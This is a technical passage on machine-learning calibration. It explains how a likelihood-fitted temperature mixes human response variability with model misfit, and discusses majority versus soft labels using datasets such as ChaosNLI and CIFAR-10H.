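In the running example, people choose the popular option 90% of the time on every item, so human entropy is 0.325 nats. With a probability of 0.74 for the top choice, the model's entropy is 0.573. The difference of 0.248 should be the misfit, and a direct calculation confirms it. On the 80% of items where the model favours the popular option, the divergence from people's 0.9 and 0.1 to the model's 0.74 and 0.26 is 0.081. On the other 20%, the model's probabilities are the other way round and the divergence is 0.917. The weighted average is

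$$0.8 \times 0.081 + 0.2 \times 0.917 = 0.248$$

Three quarters of the misfit comes from the fifth of the items where the model favours the wrong option.

The extra randomness makes simulated participants agree with each other less often than people do. Two people who answer the same item agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, while two simulated participants agree with probability $0.74^2 + 0.26^2 = 0.615$. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give an identity that also accounts for this gap. For a calibrated model with two options, the average of $q(1-q)$ over the model's probabilities equals the average of $p(1-p)$ over the true ones plus the average squared difference between them. Here that is $0.192 = 0.090 + 0.102$. Two answers disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the difference of 20.5 percentage points between the two agreement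 rates is twice the average squared difference.

We can replace the model with a better one and a worse one, keeping the same people and the gap of 1 between the logits. The better model favours the popular option on every item, and the worse one favours it on only 60% of them.

| Items where the model favours the popular option | Accuracy on individual answers | Fitted temperature | Model entropy | Human entropy | Misfit | Two simulated answers agree |
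|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 82.0% |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.573 | 0.325 | 0.248 | 61.5% |
| 60% | 0.58 | 3.10 | 0.680 | 0.325 | 0.355 | 51.3% |

The least accurate model's entropy is close to 0.693 nats, the maximum for two options, and its simulated participants agree with each other hardly more often than they would by chance. A researcher who simulated data from each of the three models would find large differences in how noisy the data were. Those differences would come entirely from the models' errors, because the people being modelled are the same in all three cases.

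Psychologists often read the fitted inverse temperature as a measure of how randomly a participant behaves. But a high fitted temperature can mean either that the participant's choices are noisy or that the model is wrong about what the participant is doing, and the loss alone usually can't distinguish the two. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) make the same point about the Brier score in *Beyond calibration*. A score of 0.15 can come from a model with perfect probabilities for unpredictable outcomes, or from one with poor probabilities for outcomes that are almost certain.

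One way to estimate how much of a model's error is noise is to compare the model with a much more flexible one. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, used a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence of trials one at a time. If the network predicts a participant much better than a psychological model does, the model is missing something. If it does no better, the remaining errors are probably noise. The researchers tested the idea on artificial agents that each followed one of three known models. The network predicted each kind of agent better than every model except the one that had generated the agent's choices. A laboratory that knew only one of the three models could use the network to judge whether an agent followed that model, and would be right for about 86% of agents.

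Ger and colleagues then studied 54 people who had completed a two-step decision task. A standard model of the task predicted the choices of participants with lower IQ scores less well. The network improved on the model no more for these participants than for the rest, so Ger and colleagues provisionally concluded that the model did worse mostly because these participants' choices were noisier, rather than because it described them less well. The method gives an upper limit on the noise, because the network may also fit the choices imperfectly.

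The same uncertainty affects large models of human choice. CORE, the small model of memory and learning, had a loss of about 0.44 nats per choice on held-out data. If training had already found the best scale for its logits, choices simulated at a temperature of 1 would also have a mean entropy of about 0.44 nats. Some of that entropy is human variability and some is misfit, but we can't tell from the total how much is due to each.

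### Log loss is proper, so why is its minimum wrong?

Log loss is proper, so people's true choice probabilities have the lowest expected loss. This does not guarantee that the likelihood-fitted temperature gives a model the right amount of randomness. Fitting finds the lowest loss only among the predictions the model can make by changing its temperature, and an inaccurate model cannot produce people's true probabilities at any temperature.

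Both premises are correct, but they refer to different minima. People's true probabilities minimise log loss among all possible sets of probabilities, chosen separately for each item. The fitted temperature minimises it only among the sets that a model with fixed logits can reach as its temperature changes. The two minima coincide only if people's true probabilities are among the reachable ones. In the running example they are not, because no temperature can correct the 20% of items on which the logits are in the wrong order.

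The search finds the reachable set of probabilities closest to people's. Mattei and Loureiro note that, as the calibration set grows, the fitted model converges to the closest one in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The closest set need not have the same entropy as people's choices, and this measure of distance favours too much entropy. The divergence grows very quickly when a model gives a low probability to something people often choose. Suppose the model's probability for its top choice rises from 0.74 to 0.90 in the running example. The divergence falls from 0.081 to zero on the items the model has right, but rises from 0.917 to 1.758 on the items it has wrong. The average divergence therefore rises, even though the right items outnumber the wrong ones four to one.

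A low loss does not guarantee even that a model is calibrated. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) describe the belief that it does as folklore and give a counterexample. They fit a logistic regression, which models the probability of an outcome as a smooth S-shaped curve, to data where the true probability is 0 on the left, 0.5 over a wide middle region and 1 on the right. The best curve rises steadily through the middle region and reaches about 0.8 at its right edge, where the true probability is still 0.5. A model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on these data, but it has a higher loss because it does not separate the left side from the right.

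Błasiok and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its probabilities would lower its log loss. Finding the best temperature rules out improvements from only one family of such functions. Clarté and colleagues likewise point out that adjusting the temperature cannot in general make a model's confidence correct at every level.

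Perfect calibration would not solve the problem either. At a probability of 0.74, the model in the running example is already calibrated, but its misfit is still 0.248 nats. All of that misfit is refinement loss, so only better logits could reduce it. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call refinement loss "information loss" because it arises when a model gives the same score to items that differ.

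### Conditions and exceptions

Entropy equals loss exactly on the choices used to fit the temperature, but only approximately on new choices, even from the same people and the same kind of items. In the running example, the loss on 1,000 new choices would typically fall within about 0.015 nats of 0.573, a small difference compared with the misfit. Larger differences arise when the new items are of another kind. The model may then make many more errors without a matching rise in its entropy, in which case its simulated choices need not be more random than people's. The split into human entropy and misfit applies to expected loss, so chance variation makes it approximate in a small sample. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examines further problems with comparing entropy and loss for text generated over many tokens.

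The result is about averages, so a model can be too random overall and not random enough on particular items. The earlier comparison of expectation consistency with minimum NLL used a model that is right 70% of the time on items with a small gap between logits and 80% of the time on items with a large one. Suppose that these figures are also how people split, 70 to 30 and 80 to 20. At the likelihood-fitted temperature of 1.94, the model and the people compare as follows:

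| Items | Model entropy | NLL | Human entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 1 | 0.661 | 0.623 | 0.611 |
| Gap 3 | 0.464 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| Average | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.556 |

The model is more random than people on the items with a small gap and less random on the others. The equation holds only for the averages, and here the total excess is tiny because the model is nearly right. Other measures of variability, such as how often two answers agree, are only loosely related to the average entropy.

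The labels also have to be individual answers. Many datasets keep only the majority label, the option that most people chose. A temperature fitted to these labels reflects how often the model matches the majority, which can make the model less random than people.

Finally, the minimum has to lie at a positive, finite temperature that the search is allowed to reach. The best of the three models has a fitted temperature of 0.46. If the safeguard forbids temperatures below 1, the search stops at 1, where the loss is 0.413 nats and the entropy 0.582. The model is then much more random than people, even though it favours the right option on every item and could have matched them perfectly. In Bayesian fitting, a prior on the temperature can similarly move the estimate away from the point where loss and entropy are equal. Sometimes a prior is hard to avoid. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility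 Maximization* (2026) relies on one to keep the estimated inverse temperature finite when every observed choice is the model's top option.

A very poor model may have no finite best-fitting temperature. For the loss to have a minimum at a finite temperature, the model must do better than guessing, meaning that the options people chose must have higher logits, on average, than options picked at random. Mattei and Loureiro state that one misclassified item is enough for the loss to have a unique minimum, but one error only excludes a temperature of zero. If the model in the running example favoured the popular option on only half of the items, its top choice would match 50% of answers. The loss would then keep falling towards 0.693 nats as the temperature rose, without reaching a minimum.

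### Why the fitted temperature is still right for forecasting

The probability of 0.74 is a sound forecast because it allows both for people's variability and for the chance that the model favours the wrong option. A forecast should include both, since someone who has only this model to go on doesn't know whether it is right about the next item.

Suppose the forecaster used 0.90 instead, because people are 90% consistent. On four items out of five, this would lower the expected loss from 0.406 to 0.325 nats. On the fifth, it would raise the loss from 1.242 to 2.083. The average would rise from 0.573 to 0.677, not much better than tossing a coin. Likewise, if a ticket pays one dollar whenever a person's answer matches the model's top choice, its fair price is 74 cents, and anyone who pays 90 cents loses 16 cents per ticket on average.

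When a researcher simulates answers by sampling from the model, all of the uncertainty in the 0.74 becomes variability in the simulated behaviour, including the part that came from the model's errors. Real participants are as consistent on the items the model gets wrong as on the rest, and 90% of them choose the option that the model ranks second.

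## Model confidence and human disagreement: two meanings of a probability

A probability of 0.74 can mean that the model's answers at this level of confidence are right 74% of the time, or that 74% of people would give this answer. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers in language processing use the same number in both senses, and test it quite differently depending on which they mean.

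The first reading is confidence calibration, which is a property of groups of items. The second has to hold for every item separately. If $x$ is the item, it requires

$$P(y = k \mid x) = p_k(x) \quad \text{for every option } k$$

The second test requires the model's probabilities to equal the response distribution on each item. When the model in the running example gives its top choice a probability of 0.74, it passes the first test but fails the second on every item, because the share of people who agree with that choice is always either 90% or 10%.

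Explanations of calibration often don't specify which event the probability refers to. For example, Baan and colleagues cite the explanation that an event predicted with 70% probability should happen in 70% of cases. The event could be a person choosing the option or the model's answer being correct.

### Uncertainty from ignorance and uncertainty from variation

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from ignorance and aleatoric if it comes from real variation in the outcomes. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give each meaning a probability of 0.5, the same as for each side of the coin. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, which means head, but not the uncertainty about the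 coin flip.

A single prediction can contain both kinds of uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of being handed a coin that may be biased. More flips would teach you about the bias, but the next flip would still be random.

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the answer given the input, and all other uncertainty as epistemic. By this definition, disagreement between people is aleatoric, since even a model that matched the response distribution exactly could not predict the next person's answer with certainty. But what counts as aleatoric depends on what the input includes, since a model that was also given the respondent's identity might make better predictions.

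Baan and colleagues match the first reading of a probability with epistemic uncertainty and the second with aleatoric uncertainty. The match is exact only if "right" means agreeing with the majority label. In the running example, the model agrees with the majority on 80% of items, so a probability of 0.80 would reflect only the model's uncertainty about which option is popular. The 0.74 is the chance of agreeing with one randomly chosen person, so it also depends on how much people's choices vary, while the 0.90 reflects only that variation.

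### A 50/50 prediction

Baan and colleagues ask whether a model giving every answer the same probability means that all the answers are plausible or that the prediction should not be trusted.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 people's answers to each item, which contains real examples of both cases. Most items are natural language inference tasks, in which people read a context and a statement and say whether the statement is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). One context describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. Fifty people chose "entailment" and fifty "neutral". In another item, a woman sits on a bench wearing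 headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Ninety-three people chose "neutral" and seven "entailment".

Suppose a model gives both answers a probability of 0.5 on both items:

| Item | People's answers | Expected log loss | Human entropy | Misfit | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 50 to 50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 50% |
| Headphones | 93 to 7 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 87% |

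The model's probabilities and its expected loss are the same on both items. On the first item, the probabilities exactly match how people's answers are divided, while on the second they reflect the model's uncertainty about which answer people give. This difference doesn't matter to someone betting on the next answer, but it matters to someone simulating participants, because two simulated participants would agree half the time on either item, whereas real people nearly always agree about the headphones.

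Several people's answers to the same item show which kind of item it is, which neither the prediction nor a single person's answer can do. Datasets like ChaosNLI are useful because they collect these answers.

For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues collected 464,500 answers to 4,645 items. They took 3,113 of the items from two older collections, SNLI and MNLI, choosing those on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed. Disagreement is therefore much more common in this part of ChaosNLI than in ordinary text. The average entropy of people's answers was 0.80 bits (0.55 nats) on the SNLI items, compared with 0.31 bits (0.21 nats) in a pilot study of 100 SNLI items on which all five annotators had agreed.

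Careless answers would look just like disagreement, so Nie and colleagues tested their annotators on items with an almost unanimous answer. Annotators had to get five of these right before starting, and about one in ten of their later items was another test. Anyone whose accuracy on the tests fell below 75% could not continue. With 100 answers per item instead of five, the majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

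Nie and colleagues also compared nine language models of the time with these answers. On the MNLI items, the smallest average divergence from people's response distribution to a model's probabilities was 0.67 nats. Giving each of the three labels a probability of one third would have reduced the divergence to 0.36 nats. The models were so overconfident that raising the temperature until the three probabilities were nearly equal would have brought them closer to people, even though the probabilities would then have reflected almost nothing the models had learned.

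### A perfect model with a calibration error of 0.25

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, used ChaosNLI to criticise the usual way of testing calibration. They imagined a model that returns the exact proportions of people's answers on every item. Its top choice is always the majority label, so its accuracy against majority labels is 100%. But wherever people disagree, its confidence is below 100%. The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), compares confidence with accuracy, so it rates this model as underconfident.

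In the running example, such a model would always have a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 1, so its ECE would be 0.10. Its ECE could reach zero only if its confidence were 1, which would misrepresent what people think.

Baan and colleagues argued that a test of calibration should compare the model with people on each item, and proposed three measures. The first is the entropy error, the model's entropy minus people's:

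$$\mathrm{EntCE}(x) = H(p(x)) - H(P(x))$$

It is positive if the model is less certain than people are. The second, the ranking score, is the share of items on which the model puts all the options in the same order as people do. The third, the distribution error, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, also known as the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{DistCE}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \bigl|p_k(x) - P_k(x)\bigr|$$

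They applied these measures to RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that they had trained further on SNLI, and to the perfect model, using the SNLI items of ChaosNLI:

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against majority labels | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against majority labels | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
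| Mean size of the entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Mean distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The perfect model has the highest ECE of the three. Temperature scaling lowered RoBERTa's ECE almost to zero but barely changed its distribution error. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature, 2.0, that gave the lowest ECE on the test items themselves, so choosing it on a separate calibration set would probably have given a somewhat higher ECE.

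The higher temperature reduced the number of items on which RoBERTa's probabilities were very far from people's responses, but also the number on which they matched well. Its entropy was on average 0.26 below people's before the correction and 0.12 above afterwards, so it went from too certain to too uncertain. It now gave noticeable probability to a third answer that hardly anyone chose.

To see what a realistic error would be, Baan and colleagues also built two artificial models from people's own answers, each using a random 20 of the 100 votes per item. The two models' distribution errors were spread over items in almost the same way, with a divergence of 0.004 between them. RoBERTa's errors should diverge far more from either model's, and in the one comparison the researchers made, the divergence was 0.688 before temperature scaling and 0.611 after.

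The three measures need not favour the same temperature as log loss. In the running example, compare the likelihood-fitted probability with the one that matches people's consistency:

| Probability of the top choice | Entropy error | Ranking score | Mean distribution error | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.248 | 0.80 | 0.256 | 0.248 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.352 |

The distribution error is lower at 0.90 because it grows only in proportion to the gap between model and people, while the misfit grows much faster when the model is confidently wrong. Baan and colleagues' distribution error is a proper scoring rule, as they describe it, only if they calculate it from the full response distribution. With one answer per item, it becomes one minus the probability of that answer, the improper rule that rewards exaggeration.

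### Scoring against individual answers

One reply to the argument about the perfect model is that the problem lies in the majority label, not in calibration. Calibration does not require a single correct answer. If "correct" means matching the answer of a randomly chosen person, the perfect model is calibrated. On items where 70% of people choose the popular option, its confidence is 0.70 and it is right 70% of the time.

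In *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, Leznik (2026) shows the difference in a simulation with two possible outcomes and a model that knows the true probabilities. If each label is a random outcome drawn from those probabilities, the model's ECE approaches zero as the number of items grows. If each label is simply the more likely outcome, the ECE stays at 0.1151 with either 500 or 10,000 items, even though the model's probabilities are correct. Leznik proposes replacing the labels in each bin with their average probability, which amounts to scoring the model against an unlimited number of individual answers.

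In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) keep ECE and change only the labels. They draw one human answer per item at random, calculate the ECE, then repeat this for a total of 100 draws and average the results.

The reply is correct for a perfect model, but a model that is calibrated on individual answers can still misdescribe how people respond to every item, as the model in the running example does at 0.74. The reply therefore does not undermine the stronger requirement that Baan and colleagues set in 2022, that a model agree with people item by item.

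### Why majority labels make a model too certain

Researchers also usually fit a temperature to majority labels. Suppose 70 out of 100 people choose one option. The majority label treats that option as the single correct answer, so a model that gives it a probability of 0.70 can lower its loss by raising that probability towards 1.

If the model ranks the majority option first on every item, lowering the temperature always reduces the negative log-likelihood of the majority choices. The best temperature is therefore zero, as it is for any network that gets its whole calibration set right. At that temperature, every simulated participant gives the same answer to an item, even where real people split 55 to 45.

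Errors pull the other way. When the model ranks another option above the majority label, a lower temperature raises the loss on that item, and the fitted temperature is a compromise between the two kinds of item. In the running example, the result depends on how often the model favours the popular option:

| Items where the model favours the popular option | Probability fitted to individual answers | Probability fitted to majority labels | People's consistency |
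|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Majority labels always give the higher probability, but they make the model more consistent than people only if its accuracy is above 90%. At exactly 90%, the model matches people only because two errors cancel: the labels leave out people's disagreement, and the model's mistakes add uncertainty. RoBERTa on ChaosNLI resembles the lower rows. Baan and colleagues used majority labels, but RoBERTa disagreed with the majority so often that it was less certain than people.

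Tao and colleagues demonstrate the other case with artificial data. Their items form three clusters, two with a clear answer and one on which people split 70 to 30. They trained a small network on majority labels and then fitted its temperature, also to majority labels. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident. ECE against majority labels fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, while ECE against individual answers rose from 6.3% to 9.6%.

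They then tested real answers, including those in CIFAR-10H. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) created that dataset for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* by collecting 511,400 judgments of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10, about 51 per photograph. Each photograph is only 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten categories, such as cat, truck or ship. Peterson and colleagues chose these photographs partly because people make few errors on sharper images, which would have left little variation to measure.

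Tao and colleagues fitted two temperatures to the same items, one with majority labels and one with the full proportions of people's answers:

| Model and dataset | Temperature from majority labels | Temperature from people's proportions | ECE on individual answers, majority labels | ECE on individual answers, people's proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10H | 2.03 | 3.18 | 4.3% | 1.5% |
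| DeBERTa, ChaosNLI | 3.81 | 5.28 | 11.6% | 3.5% |

Fitting the temperature did not require dozens of answers per item. With one randomly chosen answer for each photograph, the fitted temperature for the ResNet was 3.17 and the ECE was again 1.5%. This makes sense because the average log loss over random individual answers equals the log loss against the proportions. More flexible corrections fitted to majority labels did not help. One that recomputes every logit from all the others left an ECE of 4.5% on the photographs, slightly worse than temperature scaling with the same labels.

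### How large the effect is

In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, published in July 2026, Wisdom Dogah measured how much is lost by calibrating models to majority labels. He tested nine combinations of model and dataset: three image networks on CIFAR-10H photographs, and three language models on both the SNLI and MNLI items of ChaosNLI. For each combination, he fitted one temperature to single labels by minimising negative log-likelihood. He fitted another to half of the items with many human answers, minimising the Brier score against the proportion of people who gave each answer. He then compared the two temperatures on the other half.

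The second temperature was higher in all nine cases, by a factor of between 1.26 and 3.48. Its Brier score was also better every time, by between 0.002 and 0.134:

| Items | Ratio of the two temperatures | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 1.26 to 1.32 | 0.002 to 0.003 |
| ChaosNLI, both parts | about 2.2 to 3.5 | 0.045 to 0.134 |

For photographs, then, the penalty was tiny. The large figures for language need more caution. Nie and colleagues chose these ChaosNLI items because people disagreed about them, so results on them are weak evidence about text in general. On the MNLI items, where the improvement was largest (0.074 to 0.134), the models were right only 50% to 53% of the time, while always giving the most common label would have scored about 46%. Almost any change that makes such an inaccurate model less confident will help it, and Dogah treats the MNLI results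 as inconclusive on whether the gap grows with model size.

The two temperatures also came from different items. Dogah fitted the first to a separate validation set with ordinary labels and the second to items from the datasets with many answers, so for language the ratio reflects harder items as well as better labels. Tao and colleagues used the same items for both temperatures, and their ratio for DeBERTa on ChaosNLI was only 1.39. Their ratio for photographs was 1.57, higher than Dogah's, but their network was right on 97% of photographs and Dogah's on about 89%. From the running example, we would expect a larger effect for a more accurate network, because errors raise the fitted temperature and a more accurate network makes fewer of them.

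### Training on people's proportions

A temperature changes only the scale of the logits. To make a model less confident on the particular items that divide people, researchers can train it on soft labels, which are the proportions of people who gave each answer, instead of one correct answer per item. Because log loss is a proper scoring rule, the training loss is then lowest when the model reproduces the response distribution.

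Peterson and colleagues tried this in 2019 with eight image networks. The networks had an accuracy of 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 83.5% when the same networks were trained on single labels, and the loss fell from 0.7 to 0.5. On a set of less similar photographs, the loss fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The networks became much less confident when wrong, but only slightly less confident when right.

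In these comparisons, a network might improve only because collecting many new answers also corrects some wrong labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated out this effect. They had 480 people look at handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and at artificial digits that another network had generated to be ambiguous. About six people judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether it showed each of the ten digits. The new majority answer differed from the original label on 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the artificial ones.

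Pavlovic and colleagues then trained three small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the new soft labels. If corrected labels were the whole explanation, the second and third versions would do equally well. For LeNet, the most capable of the three networks, the average divergence from people's proportions to its probabilities was as follows:

| Training labels | MNIST, people disagreed | MNIST, people agreed | Artificial digits, people disagreed |
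|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.21 | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| New majority | 1.66 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Soft labels | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.48 |

Soft labels helped a great deal on images that people disagreed about and made no difference on the others. Compared with the new majority labels, they also raised LeNet's accuracy on the disputed images by 2.9 percentage points on MNIST and by 4.4 on the artificial digits.

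A higher temperature might have produced part of the reduction in divergence, since networks trained on majority labels tend to be too confident. But it would not explain why confidence tracked annotators' uncertainty more closely in networks trained on soft labels. On MNIST, the correlation between LeNet's confidence and the share of annotators who were unsure about an image was −0.70 with soft labels and −0.47 with majority labels. Soft labels had therefore improved the logits, not only their scale. However, these were small networks classifying single digits, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming the same for natural photographs or language.

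### Representing the two kinds of uncertainty separately

Even a model trained on soft labels will be given some items that its training didn't prepare it for. Baan and colleagues argued in 2024 that one set of probabilities cannot express both this uncertainty and the variation between people. They argued that the model's probabilities should represent only the variation between people, and that a separate measure should indicate how far to trust those probabilities, so that the model can decline to answer when its training is inadequate.

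They suggest several ways to build this second part. One is to train a separate model to predict the first model's errors from features such as that model's entropy and properties of the input. Another is to measure how far a new item lies from the training data. A third is to treat the model's parameters as uncertain, for instance by training several networks and comparing their predictions.

With several networks, we can split the entropy of their average prediction into two parts:

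$$H(\bar p) = \text{mean of } H(p^{(m)}) + \text{mean of } D(p^{(m)} \,\|\, \bar p)$$

Here $p^{(m)}$ is the prediction of network $m$ and $\bar p$ is the average over networks. The first part estimates the variation between people, and the second measures the disagreement between networks. If two networks both predict 50 to 50, the first part is 0.69 nats and the second is zero, as it should be for the parachute. If one predicts 93 to 7 and the other 7 to 93, their average is again 50 to 50, but the first part is 0.25 nats and the second is 0.44, because each network predicts that most people will agree but the two differ on which option people will choose.

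This works only if the networks' predictions differ when they have not learned what to predict. Networks trained on the same data may make the same mistake, and networks trained on majority labels may all underestimate how much people differ.

Collecting several answers to each item allows a more direct check. In the running example, the model gives every top choice a probability of 0.74, and single answers match it 74% of the time. Two people agree on an item 82% of the time, as they would if people split 90 to 10 on each item. A 74 to 26 split would produce only 61.5% agreement. People are therefore more consistent than the model's probabilities suggest, which can't be detected from single answers.

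A model could make its prediction in two layers. For each item in the example, it would assign an 80% chance to people splitting 90 to 10 in favour of its top choice and a 20% chance to them splitting 90 to 10 against it. A forecaster would average the two splits, weighted by their chances, and get a probability of 0.74 for the top choice. A researcher simulating participants could instead draw all of them from the likelier split. Any two simulated participants would then agree 82% of the time, as people do, but on a fifth of the items the simulated group would favour the option that most people reject.

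*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) develops this idea into a general method that calibrates a model on groups of several labels for the same item. In a test on CIFAR-10H that used half of the photographs for calibration and half for testing, larger groups gave more accurate estimates of the variation between people, with a significant further improvement beyond two labels. Separating this variation from the model's ignorance takes several answers per photograph, although one was enough to fit the temperature by likelihood.

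## Where the variability in human choices comes from and how it is measured

Several answers to the same item show how much people vary, but not why. The softmax turns a network's logits into probabilities, but psychologists and economists have also long used it as a theory of how people choose. In such a theory, the temperature should reflect something about the people, and what it reflects depends on where the randomness comes from.

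### The softmax as a theory of choice

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the rule in 1959 from one assumption: the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on what else is available. Someone who picks tea twice as often as coffee will still do so after juice joins the menu. Each option then has a positive strength $v_k$, and

$$P(k) = \frac{v_k}{v_1 + \dots + v_K}$$

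Writing each strength as $e^{z_k/T}$ turns this into the softmax.

The assumption fails when some options are nearly identical. Suppose a commuter drives on half of all days and takes a red bus on the other half. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, Luce's rule predicts that the commuter will drive on only a third of days, even though the new bus gives them no reason to drive less.

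Economists derive the same formula from random utility models, in which a person gives each option a utility $U_k = V_k + \varepsilon_k$, where $V_k$ is a fixed value and $\varepsilon_k$ a random term, and chooses the option with the highest utility. If the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail) with scale $s$, the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax of the values at temperature $T = s$. The standard deviation of each random term is about $1.28s$. In the running example, the two logits differ by 1, so a 90% preference for the popular option requires a scale of 0.46.

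Choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of the values to the temperature. Robinson and Chase (2017), in *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, point out that this creates a difficulty for studies of depression, because a patient who cares half as much about every reward produces the same probabilities as one who chooses with twice the temperature.

Robinson and Chase also simulated participants with varying attitudes to risk and temperatures between 0 and 2, who made 100 choices between a sure 50 cents and an even chance of a dollar. The share of risky choices closely followed the attitude to risk at low temperatures, but stayed near 50% at high temperatures whatever the attitude. A difference in risky choices between patients and volunteers could therefore come from a difference in their attitudes to risk or in how noisy their choices are.

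### Two readings of the temperature

Psychologists usually attribute the random term to the person, which makes the temperature a measure of how noisy that person is. Attention wanders and the brain represents values imprecisely, so the same person may choose differently tomorrow. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, attributes inconsistent choices to a trade-off in which more precise representations would make people more consistent but would require more energy from the brain.

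Economists often interpret the random term as the effect of whatever the analyst has not observed. For example, a commuter with a bad knee may drive every morning. A researcher who knows only fares and journey times sees that some people drive while others with the same fares and times take the bus, and has to treat the difference as random. If the researcher also had data on knee problems and included it in the model, the temperature fitted to the same choices would be lower.

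A fitted temperature reflects both people's own variability and the model's errors. For the three models of the same people, it ranged from 0.46 to 3.10, and only the 0.46 came from people's own variability. Jepma, Schaaf and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, give the same warning about real data. They compared 25 adolescents with 35 adults on a task with two options of unknown value, and the adolescents appeared to explore more when their choices were modelled. But they note that the inverse temperature also includes variance the model can't explain, for instance because the model is wrong, and that this matters when comparing groups. If a model describes adults better than adolescents, the adolescents will look noisier even if they are not.

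Robinson and Chase describe a possible example of such an error. Some people stay with an option after a win and switch after a loss, regardless of earlier outcomes. Fitting a model that assumes gradual learning to their choices can produce a high temperature estimate, even though the rule is fully predictable.

In Pulcu and Browning's (2025) *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, 70 participants chose between two shapes whose wins and losses varied from trial to trial. Sometimes the average payoff shifted, and sometimes payoffs only fluctuated around a fixed average. An ideal learner gives recent outcomes more weight when the average shifts and less when payoffs only fluctuate. Participants made the first adjustment but did not consistently make the second.

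Pulcu and Browning then gave the ideal learner coarser estimates of how much payoffs were shifting and fluctuating. This version often misclassified fluctuations as shifts. When they sorted the trials by the coarse learner's estimates, they found that participants made both adjustments as they should. Part of that match was inevitable, because they had tuned the coarseness to the same choices. But pupil size, which they had not used for the tuning, also followed the coarse learner's estimates. Much of the apparent failure to adapt was therefore a consistent response to a mistaken belief, and a better model can predict such responses.

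*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) recommends fitting each candidate strategy both with and without imprecision in carrying it out. Otherwise, researchers may mistake imprecise use of the right strategy for use of a wrong one.

Even a perfect fit to the choice probabilities doesn't reveal whether anything random happened when the person chose. DiMattina and Baker (2019), in *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, fitted a neural network to people's judgments of whether a boundary between two textures leaned left or right. They turned its probabilities into choices either by always picking the likelier answer or by drawing at random from the probabilities. The random draw adds no parameter, so the fitted network gives no basis for choosing between the two methods. Repeating the items helps, because a person whose choices only look random to the analyst will make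 the same choices again.

### Differences between people and inconsistency within one person

Response variability has two sources that pooled answers cannot separate. People may hold different but stable opinions, or each person may answer the same question differently at different times. In *Noise in Cognition*, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use the word "noise" only for this variability within a person.

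The running example is compatible with either. Each person could pick the popular option with probability 0.9 every time they see an item. Or each person could always make the same choice on a given item, with nine people in ten picking the popular option and one in ten picking the other.

| Measure | Everyone wavers | Stable opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the popular option | 90% | 90% |
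| Entropy of the pooled answers | 0.325 nats | 0.325 nats |
| Two people agree | 82% | 82% |
| One person agrees with their own earlier answer | 82% | 100% |
| Best accuracy for a model that knows the item but not the person | 90% | 90% |
| Best accuracy for a model that also knows the person | 90% | 100% |

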